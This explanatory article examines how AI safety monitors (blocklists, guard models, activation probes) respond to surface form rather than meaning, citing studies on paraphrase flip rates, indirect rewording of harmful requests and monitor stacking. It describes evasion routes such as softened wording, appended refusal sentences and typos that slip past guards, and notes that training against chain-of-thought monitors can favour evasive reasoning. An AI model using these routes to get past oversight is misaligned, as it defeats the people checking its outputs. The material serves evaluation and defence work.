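# Monitors that match form and rewrites that keep meaning in AI oversight

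## What does it mean for a monitor to match form rather than meaning?

In AI oversight, a monitor is any automated or human check that reads a system's input, output, reasoning or code and decides whether to flag it under a policy, which is a rule about what must not get through. The software may then block the flagged text, hold it for human review, or just log it. Developers rely on monitors because no staff could read everything a popular AI system writes, and because training a model to behave well does not guarantee that it will.

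Most policies concern meaning. For example, a rule against burglary instructions covers them in any wording. But many monitors respond at least partly to the wording, so a rewrite that keeps the meaning can change the monitor's verdict.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the job of a monitor as predicting properties of an AI agent's behaviour. It lists what a monitor might work from: the agent's actions, its outputs, the activations inside its neural network, and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. On outputs the usual monitor is a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. On reasoning it is typically a second language model that reads the chain of thought for signs of, say, cheating on a task. Code has its own reviewers, human or automated, who look for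 flaws that an AI may have planted on purpose, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists code review as a layer of defence separate from chain-of-thought monitoring. The fourth kind of monitor looks for steganography, the hiding of a message inside an apparently ordinary text. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) warns that hidden channels of this sort could undermine the monitoring of reasoning too. (Some monitors skip the text altogether: an activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead.)

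### A launch date to protect

Suppose a company will launch a product on 12 March and wants to keep the date secret from outsiders. Its staff use an AI assistant to write to customers, and a monitor must stop any message that reveals the date.

The surface form of a message is the characters, words, syntax or layout that express its content. "We launch on 12 March" and "Launch day is the twelfth of March" differ in surface form but are semantically equivalent, meaning that they agree in every respect relevant to the monitor's policy. Programs are semantically equivalent if they behave the same way. Changing one message or program into an equivalent one is a meaning-preserving rewrite.

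Under that definition, whether two messages are equivalent depends on the policy. "We launch on 12 March" and "Priya says we launch on 12 March" are equivalent under the launch-date rule, since a customer learns the same date from either, but only the second breaks a rule against naming employees. Similarly, "We launch on 12 March" and "We launch in March" both break a rule against revealing the month, but only the first breaks a rule against revealing the day. So no single list of synonyms will work for every monitor, and a tool that removes differences that are irrelevant to one rule may remove differences that matter under another.

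Some policies are about form. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) separates semantic constraints on a model's output, such as a ban on instructions for illegal acts, from syntactic ones, such as a ban on any slur from a given list. If the company's rule had been "never print the characters 12 March", a plain text search would be a perfect monitor, and "the twelfth of March" would not be a leak. Problems arise when a company uses a text search to enforce a semantic policy.

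### What a blocklist misses

Suppose the company first installs a blocklist with the single entry "12 March". The obvious upgrade is a date normaliser, a program that finds expressions of time and converts them to one machine-readable form. *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "three days ago", which becomes 2024-08-22 if said on 25 August 2024. The upgraded monitor compares calendar dates instead of letters.

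| Wording | Blocklist | Date normaliser | What the reading takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12 March" | flags | flags | nothing more |
| "the twelfth of March" | misses | flags | a table of number words |
| "12/03" | misses | depends on a setting | the writer's convention |
| "three days before the Ides of March" | misses | flags if someone has entered the Ides | a calendar fact and a subtraction |
| "the same day as last year" | misses | misses | the date of last year's launch |

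*TEMPS* (2026), a paper on searching text by time, sorts time expressions by what anchors them. An absolute date needs no context, a deictic expression like "yesterday" depends on when it is said, an anaphoric one depends on an earlier reference, and a duration covers a span of time. "The twelfth of March" is absolute, and fixed rules are enough to interpret it.

The date "12/03" is ambiguous. W3C's *Date formats* explains that Americans put the month first and most of Europe puts the day first, so it means 3 December in Chicago and 12 March in Paris. Normalisers therefore have to guess. According to its manual page, *Settings*, the widely available program dateparser reads "02-03-2016" as 3 February, but as 2 March if the French word "le" comes before it. The default for English is month first, and Scrapinghub's *DateParser Documentation* (2026) warns users not to expect anything else for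 British or Australian English. With that default, a London employee who writes "12/03" to mean 12 March gets the launch date past the monitor, while a colleague who writes "03/12" to mean 3 December sets off the alarm. Changing the setting would only move the errors to the American staff. The company could flag both readings, but it would then stop many messages about 3 December.

The same ambiguity appears in tests of language models on dates. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) asks which date falls 10,000 days before 5/4/2025 and accepts both 18 November and 17 December 1997, because 5/4/2025 can mean 5 April or 4 May.

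The Ides of March is the 15th, so three days before it is the 12th. The subtraction is routine. SCATE, the scheme for describing time that Su and colleagues turn into runnable code, has operators that move a date backward or forward by a given number of units. The entry for the Ides is the weak point, since somebody has to think of it in advance. (And a classicist could still cause confusion. The Romans counted inclusively, so their "fourth day before the Ides" is also 12 March.)

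A calendar alone is not enough to work out the date meant by "the same day as last year". Su and colleagues note that systems built on the older ISO-TimeML standard cannot handle expressions tied to an event, such as "three weeks postoperative", which makes sense only to someone who knows the date of the operation. Here the reader needs to know the date of last year's launch. That date may be in the company's records or in a customer's memory, and a customer who has forgotten it learns nothing from the message. Whether the text reveals the secret therefore depends partly on who is reading.

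### Two remedies, and two ways to be wrong

The date normaliser is an example of canonicalization, which means converting every input to one standard form before the check so that equivalent inputs become identical. The check can stay as crude as before, but canonicalization helps only where someone can write rules that cover the equivalent forms.

The other remedy is a semantic monitor, which judges what a text means or what a program does, regardless of its surface form. The company might give a language model each message, along with the date of last year's launch, and have it judge whether a customer could work out the launch date. A good enough model would catch every message in the table, though "12/03" would still be ambiguous.

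A monitor that is meant to judge meaning can still match form, however. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports the safety scores a guard model gave to two polite refusals. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." scored 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." scored 0.41, which counts as unsafe because it is below the threshold of 0.5. The policy was about whether the response is harmful, and both refusals are harmless, even though the second hints that the user asked for something bad. The word "unsafe" probably caused the lower score.

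Language models also have trouble with dates. Bhatia and colleagues found that all ten models in their main comparison could mostly tell when two formats named the same day, with accuracies from 88% to 97%. GPT-4o-mini scored 96% on this task, but only 57% on date arithmetic and 53% on questions that required placing a date in context. The models were small or are now old, so these scores are out of date. Part of the difficulty came from how models split text into pieces before processing it, which can turn "20250312" into "202", "503" and "12". *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this splitting remains a serious handicap in languages with little training data, but that its link with accuracy is much weaker in English, German and Chinese.

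The remedies can be used together. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) describes a system for medical notes in which a neural model finds a phrase like "within five weeks" and fixed rules calculate the date from the day of the visit. When a date is wrong, a person can check whether the model linked the wrong phrase or the rules converted it wrongly.

Both remedies are meant to prevent a verdict from changing when the meaning has not. The opposite error is to give the same verdict even though the meaning has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that neural networks make both errors at once, because they are too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and not sensitive enough to changes that matter. A monitor or a standard form is excessively invariant when it treats inputs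 with different meanings as the same.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the pair precisely. Here f(x) is the label the classifier gives an input x, and O(x) is the true label. The definitions start with an x for which f(x) = O(x), which is then changed slightly to x*.

- Excessive sensitivity: f(x*) ≠ f(x), although O(x*) = O(x).
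- Excessive invariance: f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x).

The launch-date monitor gives many examples of the second kind. If the normaliser drops the year because people seldom write it, the date in "we moved offices on 12 March 2019" becomes identical to the secret. If a message mentions only "March", dateparser by default fills in today's day of the month, so on the twelfth of any month it reads "March" as 12 March. Its manual also warns that, with one optional setting on, it can find a date in "Chapter 12 March of the Penguins", a phrase the original blocklist would also flag.

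Making the blocklist more tolerant of misspellings would not make it match meaning, because distance in letters does not correspond to distance in meaning. Suppose it matches anything within a few typing edits of "12 March". It would then match "13 March", which is one edit away but a different date. It would miss "The twelfth of March", which is fourteen edits away, and a tolerance wide enough to include that phrase would also match every string of fourteen characters or fewer. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that corresponds to the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

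Their experiments show what happens when designers use a poor measure of distance. One classifier of handwritten digits came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change below a certain size could alter its correct answer. The researchers then made changes within that size that turned one digit into another. On the images they altered by hand, the classifier agreed with human labellers 12% of the time, because the guarantee kept its answer the same even though the digit had changed.

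### Putting numbers on it

Three rates come up often in this field. To illustrate them, suppose the staff write 100 messages, of which 20 reveal the launch date and 80 do not.

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. If the blocklist flags 8 of the 20 leaks, its recall is 40%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags. If the blocklist also flags 2 of the 80 harmless messages, its false positive rate is 2.5%. The normaliser might flag 15 of the leaks and 6 of the harmless messages, for a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 7.5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a leak is compared with a held-up message.

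Neither figure isolates the effect of wording. To measure that, an evaluator rewrites each message in a set several ways without changing its meaning, then runs the monitor on the originals and the rewrites. The label flip rate is the share of messages for which at least one rewrite changes the verdict. With 10 messages and four rewrites of each, the rate is 30% if 3 of the messages have at least one rewrite that changes the verdict.

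Because the label flip rate counts cases where at least one rewrite changes the verdict, it rises with the number of rewrites tried. If each rewrite independently has a 5% chance of changing the verdict, four rewrites give a rate of about 19%, and twenty give about 64%. Two published rates are comparable only if the testers tried similar numbers of rewrites.

A low label flip rate also doesn't prove that a monitor is good. A monitor that never flags anything has a label flip rate of zero and a recall of zero. Pinneri and Louizos saw a milder version of this problem when they trained guard models to give consistent scores. One of their methods sharply reduced flips, apparently by pushing all scores towards "safe", and accuracy on a standard test fell.

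### People who write differently, and people who search

All the counting so far assumes that staff write as they please, without thinking about the monitor. This produces natural variation, where one person writes "12 March", another writes "March 12th", and a third gives the date in Roman style. An adversary, by contrast, looks for a wording that will get past the monitor.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* what such a person has to keep fixed. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally must preserve the content of that match, though viewers will tolerate odd cropping. Someone else may be free to produce any input that carries a certain payload. An employee who wants to tell a rival the launch date has this greater freedom, because the message can be about anything as long as it conveys the date. Testing the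 monitor on close paraphrases of "We launch on 12 March" therefore covers only a small part of what that employee might write.

If 2% of the wordings people naturally use get past the monitor, its recall among ordinary staff is 98%. But someone who can see the verdict and try again will get past it in about fifty attempts on average, even choosing wordings at random, and in fewer with any skill.

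Gilmer and colleagues also point out that the defender has a large advantage if the other side moves first. Staff who ignore the monitor have in effect moved first, so the company can collect a month of messages, see how people write dates, and repair the gaps. Those messages are a poor guide to what someone who adapts to each repair will write next. Pinneri and Louizos argue that coping with natural variation is a prerequisite for withstanding attack, which seems right, but it isn't sufficient.

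Training can produce wording that evades a monitor even if no one intends it. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever a monitor flags its chain of thought, this favours reasoning that goes unflagged, which may be the same misbehaviour in different words. OpenAI names direct optimization pressure on chains of thought as one way monitoring could degrade, and has committed to not applying such pressure to its frontier reasoning models.

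## How much do safety classifiers' verdicts change with wording alone?

A guard model takes a prompt or a response, along with a list of forbidden categories, and assigns a probability to each label it could write next, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" is the text's score, and the software flags any text that scores above a threshold chosen by the developer. A rewrite changes the verdict only if it moves the score across that threshold, so the share of rewrites that change the verdict depends on the threshold as well as the guard.

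Researchers choose thresholds in different ways. Pinneri and Louizos, whose scores are reversed (1 means safe), set theirs at 0.5. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sets a separate threshold for each guard so that it flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Every guard then has the same false positive rate on those prompts, which makes their recall comparable.

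### Rewording a response

Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models: a small and a large version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, and then rephrased its own answers. Pinneri and Louizos used the same model to check which rephrasings kept the meaning, and discarded the rest. The table gives the label flip rate, grouped by how safe the guard rated the original answer.

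| Guard and size (billions of parameters) | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian, 2 | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| Granite Guardian, 8 | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |

Flips in the ambiguous group are expected, since those scores start near the threshold. The confidently unsafe group looks more worrying because rewording changed the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" about half the time, but those figures probably come from very few answers.

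The paper doesn't report how many answers fell into each group. It gives flip rates to two decimal places for all answers that scored below 0.5, and these rates match simple fractions. For example, 59.09% is 13/22 and 79.49% is 31/39, and the other four also match fractions with denominators below 60. A percentage picked at random would match such a fraction only about one time in ten, so each guard probably classified only a few dozen answers as unsafe. A result of 13 out of 22 is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 77%. The figures for confidently safe answers are much more precise, since a rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 answers.

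Some of the flips may also be correct, because the rewording may have changed the meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the Qwen judge was right 64% of the time when it said two sentences meant the same. It probably did better on deliberate paraphrases, since more of those are equivalent. In one of the paper's examples, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The second instruction has a different meaning because it lets authorised people in. Still, a version in pirate talk that kept the original meaning scored 0.88.

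The researchers avoided this problem with two sets of paraphrases that people wrote and checked. The refusals that scored 0.98 and 0.41 are part of a pattern. The larger Llama Guard gave one plain, apologetic refusal an average score of 0.98, but after at least one prompt that refusal's score differed by 0.96 from another refusal's. So the wording of a refusal seldom affected this guard's verdict, but occasionally decided it. Unusual styles such as legalese and mock Shakespeare had a larger effect, flipping the verdict on between 6% and 49% of the answers a guard had confidently rated safe, depending on the guard.

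In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) traced one such weakness to training data. WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guards, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". A guard can do well in training by treating the language of refusal as a sign of safety. To test this, the researchers added a sentence of refusal to harmful responses without removing the harmful content, so both versions are equivalent under a policy about harmful content. At least one of three such sentences changed the verdict of WildGuard, a guard trained on that dataset, to "unharmful" on 38% of 282 harmful responses. Three control sentences had the same effect on only 0.7%. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe responses switched on about 5%, little more than with the control sentences.

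Framing can push verdicts in either direction. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), one change of framing moved 34 of Llama Guard 4's verdicts from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. Another moved 16 verdicts, all from safe to unsafe. The layout of the policy matters too. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a policy's exceptions were moved from the individual rules to a section at the front, without changing their content. This flipped up to 9.1% of safety judges' verdicts, on top of the share that changed when the judges ran again on the same input.

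### Ordinary paraphrase often changes little

A test that ignores this background rate will attribute random noise to wording. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) accounts for it with a placebo condition and finds that English paraphrases changed the verdicts of guards for AI agents at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the placebo did. With one small exception, no style of paraphrase lowered any guard's recall, and for most guards heavier rewording caused no more flips than light rewording. This conflicts less with Pinneri and Louizos than it seems to, because the guards they tested also gave stable verdicts on nearly all confidently safe answers. Their label flip rate also counts an answer if any of its paraphrases flips, whereas the placebo study pools all paraphrases.

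Results vary more when the notation changes. *ToolRosetta* (2026) tests guards that check an AI agent's proposed actions, with each action written as Python code, a shell command or prose. On one of its two test sets, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed no verdicts between the code versions, and Claude Sonnet 5 missed one more of 352 unsafe steps. Four of the five specialised guards were less stable. The least stable was TS-Guard, whose flip rate was 15.6 percentage points above the placebo rate when actions appeared as shell commands. Its training examples were in JSON. A newer guard from the same group, trained on pairs of examples with the same context but different actions, stayed within 1.1 points of the placebo rate.

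### Rewording a request

Karne tested large changes in explicitness, meaning how directly a prompt states its aim, whatever it asks for. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them so that each existed in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Two models, one of them the main rewriter, checked that the request stayed the same. Two people then reviewed 100 of the sets. One found the same request in all three versions in 97% of the sets, and the other found this in all of them. They usually agreed that the indirect version was the least explicit, but often couldn't tell which of the other two was blunter, so the comparison between indirect and blunt is the most reliable.

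The guards were supposed to protect Google's Gemma 4 31B, which received each version eight times. A version counts as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the 647 indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one.

Four guards showed the opposite trend, flagging fewer requests as the wording softened.

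| Guard | Flags, blunt | Flags, indirect | Recall, indirect and refused | Recall, indirect and answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 153 |

The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict, are less certain than the others. Its scores cluster so close to 1 that the threshold is within a hundred-millionth of 1, and between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from run to run. Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

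The number of misses depends heavily on the threshold. WildGuard gave a random indirect request a higher score than a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, so its scores still reflected the harm. With its threshold set to flag 10% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, it missed only 39 of the 344 requests. But few services could tolerate that many false alarms, and Llama Guard 3 still missed 272 requests at the same 10% rate. When Karne set the 1% threshold on a different collection of harmless conversations, the four guards each missed between 258 and 330 requests.

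### Which misses matter

Developers usually report a guard's recall over a whole benchmark of harmful prompts, but the useful figure is recall on the prompts that the protected model would answer, since only the guard can block those. Flagging a prompt that the model would have refused anyway prevents no harm, though it might help a company spot a suspicious account.

A guard's overall benchmark figure can hide a low detection rate on the requests that a model answers. Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of the direct requests overall, but only 35% of the 71 that Gemma answered, compared with 83% of the 576 that it refused. The overall figure is close to the rate for refused requests because there were eight times as many of them. At every level of explicitness, every guard caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones.

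Which requests belong in the calculation depends on the model. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. Of these prompts, 53% carried a malicious label, but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from at least one model, and 18 prompts drew one from all seven. The gap is partly one of definition, because many of the labels marked attempts to override a system's instructions, which need not ask for anything harmful. Even so, a developer can't use tests on someone else's model to measure this kind of recall for their own. When Karne repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, the model answered 482 of the indirect requests. The best guard missed 195 of the 470 requests that the model had refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one.

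A guard that reads the response doesn't have to guess what the model will do. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, 6% of WildGuard's flags were right without extra training when it saw only the prompt, compared with 50% when it also saw the response. But when a guard reads the response, the response's wording can affect its verdict, including the refusal language that Feng and colleagues tested.

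### Is an indirect request just a milder one?

Karne graded each answer against the original request to address the objection that the softer wording asks for something less harmful, in which case Gemma was right to answer and the guards were right to let the request through. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people compared 200 of the answers with the original requests and judged nearly all of them usable for what the original had asked.

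That is good evidence that the indirect wording obtained the same help. It is weaker evidence about the people who would use such wording, since a novelist or a safety researcher may ask indirectly for innocent reasons. The blunt and indirect versions are equivalent under a rule against giving out dangerous information, but they may not be under a rule against helping people with bad intentions, because the blunt version is much better evidence of intent.

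Severity could also mislead if the indirect requests Gemma answered were less serious than the ones it refused. Karne checked this by sorting requests into eight categories of harm. Over the four guards together, recall was higher on refused requests in every category, by factors of 1.13 to 1.88. Severity could still vary within a category, but the 344 requests avoid this problem because they allow a comparison between versions of the same request.

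### Probes have the same weakness

An activation probe doesn't process the words directly, so it might seem less dependent on them. It also takes little compute because, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains, it reuses what the protected model has already computed instead of running a second model on the text.

Karne tested two probes and Latent Guard, a related method that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Each missed 259 to 270 of the 344 requests, more than any text guard except Llama Guard 3. Among the indirect requests, they caught 66% to 71% of those that Gemma refused and only 21% to 24% of those it answered.

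The likely reason is that the wording that misleads the model also misleads the probes. Karne measured how far each request's activations pointed in the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. This reading was on average 3.8 standard deviations lower for the softer version of a request, which Gemma answered, than for the blunt version (with the standard deviation measured on harmless prompts). If a low reading makes the model more willing to answer, a probe that relies on the same reading will fail to flag the harmful requests that the model is more likely to answer.

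Other experiments suggest that classifiers rely on more superficial cues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but some caught almost no harmful prompts in unfamiliar datasets. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the familiar data. This shows only that the datasets were easy to separate by vocabulary, so the researchers also replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless, which is excessive invariance, since the verdict usually stayed the same when the meaning changed. When the prompts were paraphrased to remove the familiar sentence pattern, the probes recognised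 83% to 100% as harmless, which shows that their verdicts had depended on that pattern.

Typing errors can hide a malicious prompt from a probe. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typos to each message, such as a neighbouring key or a missing full stop. With the false positive rate set at 1%, the recall of a probe that read only the end of the message fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A typo strongly disturbs the model's activations where it occurs, but most of the disturbance fades within about ten tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), so a probe that reads a single position is less reliable when a typo is nearby. Probes that read the whole message lost at most half a percentage point. When the researchers corrupted every second word, even the more robust of these lost about 3.8 points.

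Later papers make more modest claims for probes. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) improves how well probes transfer to new data but does not claim that its probe detects harmfulness itself. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in similar phrasing. Even if a probe scores the harmful request higher in every pair, a harmful request in one pair can score below a harmless request in another. When this happens, any single threshold must either miss some harmful requests or block some harmless ones.

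### Stacking monitors

A second monitor might catch requests that the first one misses. If each misses 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%.

Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, flagging a request if either monitor did. The best pair reduced the misses among the 344 requests from 153 to 108, but it also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At that false positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne limited each pair to a total false positive rate of 1%, none beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores instead helped for only one pair, which missed 133. All seven monitors together missed 184, more than the best one alone, because each had to flag fewer requests to keep total false alarms down.

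Fifteen of the monitor pairs missed more requests together than independence would predict, but by at most about 13%. The larger overlap was that all seven monitors were weak on the same kind of request, softly worded ones that the model answers. Combining two monitors would therefore still leave a high miss rate on those requests, even if their misses were independent.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found much more overlap in what monitors of AI agents' actions miss. Two language models each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, the two together would have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but paired with one of those models it missed 1.3%, almost exactly what independence predicts. So a crude check on form can add more than a second language model, provided that it fails on different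 cases.

The benefit is limited, because the rules missed 52.9% of actions from a domain they did not target, and nobody in the study was trying to evade them. Yang also cannot tell how much of the overlap between language models comes from a shared way of judging and how much from some actions being hard to judge. Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on the method.

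### Steering a guard towards bluntness

Karne also looked for the cause of the misses inside Qwen3Guard. For half of the requests, Karne calculated the average shift in the guard's activations from the indirect version to the blunt one. Karne then took indirect requests that Gemma answers, all from the other half, and pushed the guard's activations in the direction of that shift while it processed the unchanged text. A push of strength 1 is as long as the average distance between a request's indirect and blunt versions.

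| Direction of the push | No push | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From indirect to blunt | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| The same, without the guard's harm direction | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| From indirect to blunt, learned from harmless prompts | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

The entries are the share of requests that the guard flagged. The random pushes show that disturbing the activations isn't enough; the direction matters. And since a direction learned entirely from harmless prompts had nearly the full effect, the guard seems to treat bluntness itself as a sign of harm. (Training on all three wordings of each request made its verdicts depend much less on bluntness, at some cost in false alarms.)

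The experiment doesn't prove this, since it covers only one guard and one way of finding a direction. Karne removed a single harm direction, but a model may spread information about harm over several, and the rest would remain in the push. The direction learned from harmless prompts also raised the guard's internal harm reading by at least as much as the original direction did at full strength, so the two properties are hard to separate inside this guard. The push also acted on eight layers of the network at once, which may have put the guard in a state that no real sentence produces, so it could change the verdict in a different way than ordinary rewording does.

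## Can a classifier be made to judge meaning?

If a guard treats blunt wording as a sign of harm, its developer can try to train it not to. Researchers have tried this with and without labelled examples. Another approach is to give the guard more context, such as the policy it enforces or the whole conversation.

### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos train a guard to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score. Nobody has to label the answers as safe or unsafe. The method has four steps:

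1. A language model paraphrases an answer several times, then discards any paraphrase that it judges to have a different meaning.
2. The guard scores each version, which gives scores p₁ to pₙ between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe).
3. A fixed rule combines these scores into one target, p̂.
4. Training adjusts the guard to shrink the average distance between the scores and the target.

That average distance is the L1 loss:

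L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

The rule in step 3 matters a lot. Suppose a guard gives five wordings of a harmful answer the scores 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the five. If the target is the mean, 0.52, the loss is 0.324, and training that brought the loss to zero would give every wording a score of 0.52. The guard would then catch all five, but the two high scores would have dropped to just above the threshold. This lowering of high scores probably explains the drift towards "safe" in the experiments, where some guards trained on mean targets no longer rated any answer as confidently unsafe. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a test set with human safety labels, fell by about 1%.

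Pinneri and Louizos propose a skew-aware target instead. They convert the scores to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and use the quartiles to check for a long tail on one side. If the tail is at the high end, the target is a low score, such as the 25th percentile. If the tail is at the low end, the target is the 75th percentile, and if there is no clear tail, it is the 40th. In the example, the two high scores form the tail, so the target is 0.25 and training pushes all five wordings towards "unsafe".

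This works only if the guard is right about most of the wordings. Suppose another harmful answer gets 0.30, 0.80, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95. The tail is now at the low end and the target is 0.94, so training removes the one correct verdict, 0.30. Changing the percentiles would not fix this in general, because the method never uses the correct label.

The table shows each guard before and after training with skew-aware targets. The last column covers styles that were not in the training data, such as legalese and pirate talk.

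| Guard and size (billions of parameters) | Average label flip rate | Accuracy on BeaverTails | Flip rate on unseen styles, answers rated confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 | 51% → 18% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 13% → 17% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 | 45% → 25% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 6% → 10% |
| Granite Guardian, 2 | 28% → 15% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 49% → 30% |
| Granite Guardian, 8 | 28% → 9% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 19% → 27% |
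| ShieldGemma, 2 | 35% → 7% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 12% → 10% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 | 30% → 16% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 10% → 4% |

On average, the flip rate fell by 58% and accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. The fall in flips is less reliable than it looks. Each average weights the unsafe, ambiguous and safe groups equally, though the unsafe group is small. Training also moves answers between groups, which can change a group's flip rate even if no verdict changes. Pinneri and Louizos show this with temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds score by a constant. This can't move a probability across 0.5, so it changes no verdicts, yet it cut ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous group from 50% to 3%. The accuracy gains are better evidence that the guards improved, since regrouping can't produce them. But ShieldGemma, though more consistent, was still wrong about half the time.

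The training carried over only partly to unseen styles. After training, three of the six guards flipped more often on answers they had rated confidently safe. All six flipped less often on those they had rated confidently unsafe, though these groups were again small.

Mistakes in the paraphrases can also train a classifier to ignore real differences in meaning. Training lowered Llama Guard's score for "Prevent any unauthorized access", an inexact paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", from 0.90 to 0.44, so both sentences are now classified as unsafe. A stricter filter would reduce these mistakes. When the judge accepted only pairs it rated at least 98% likely to be equivalent, 92% of the accepted pairs were equivalent, but it accepted only 6.5% of all the equivalent pairs.

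### Training on both sides of the label

Karne split the 647 harmful requests, each in three wordings, into 450 for training and 197 for testing. Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on several mixtures of labeled data, each time resetting its threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%.

The table reports recall on 105 indirect test requests that Gemma answers. The "harm words" column uses XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python process. The last column averages recall over 24 benchmarks not used in training.

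| Training data | Recall | False positives, indirect wording | False positives, harm words | Recall, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
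| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Both in three wordings, plus matched negatives and distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

The original wordings raised recall from 24% to 42%, and the three wordings raised it to 98%. Karne repeated the original wordings so that both mixtures had the same number of examples, so the larger gain came from variety. But the guard now also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Nearly all the indirect text in its training data was labeled "unsafe", so it had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm.

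Rewriting harmless requests in the same three ways mostly solved this, with 89% recall and 1.1% false positives. Each level of directness now appeared 450 times under each label, so the guard couldn't reduce its training loss by using directness alone to predict the label. The original guard caught only 68% of the test requests, even with a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary harmless prompts.

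In general, a style that appears under only one label becomes a shortcut for the classifier. The false alarms about harm words have the same cause, since the ordinary harmless prompts seldom contained such words. Another example is the training data that Feng and colleagues examined, in which every refusal was labeled "unharmful".

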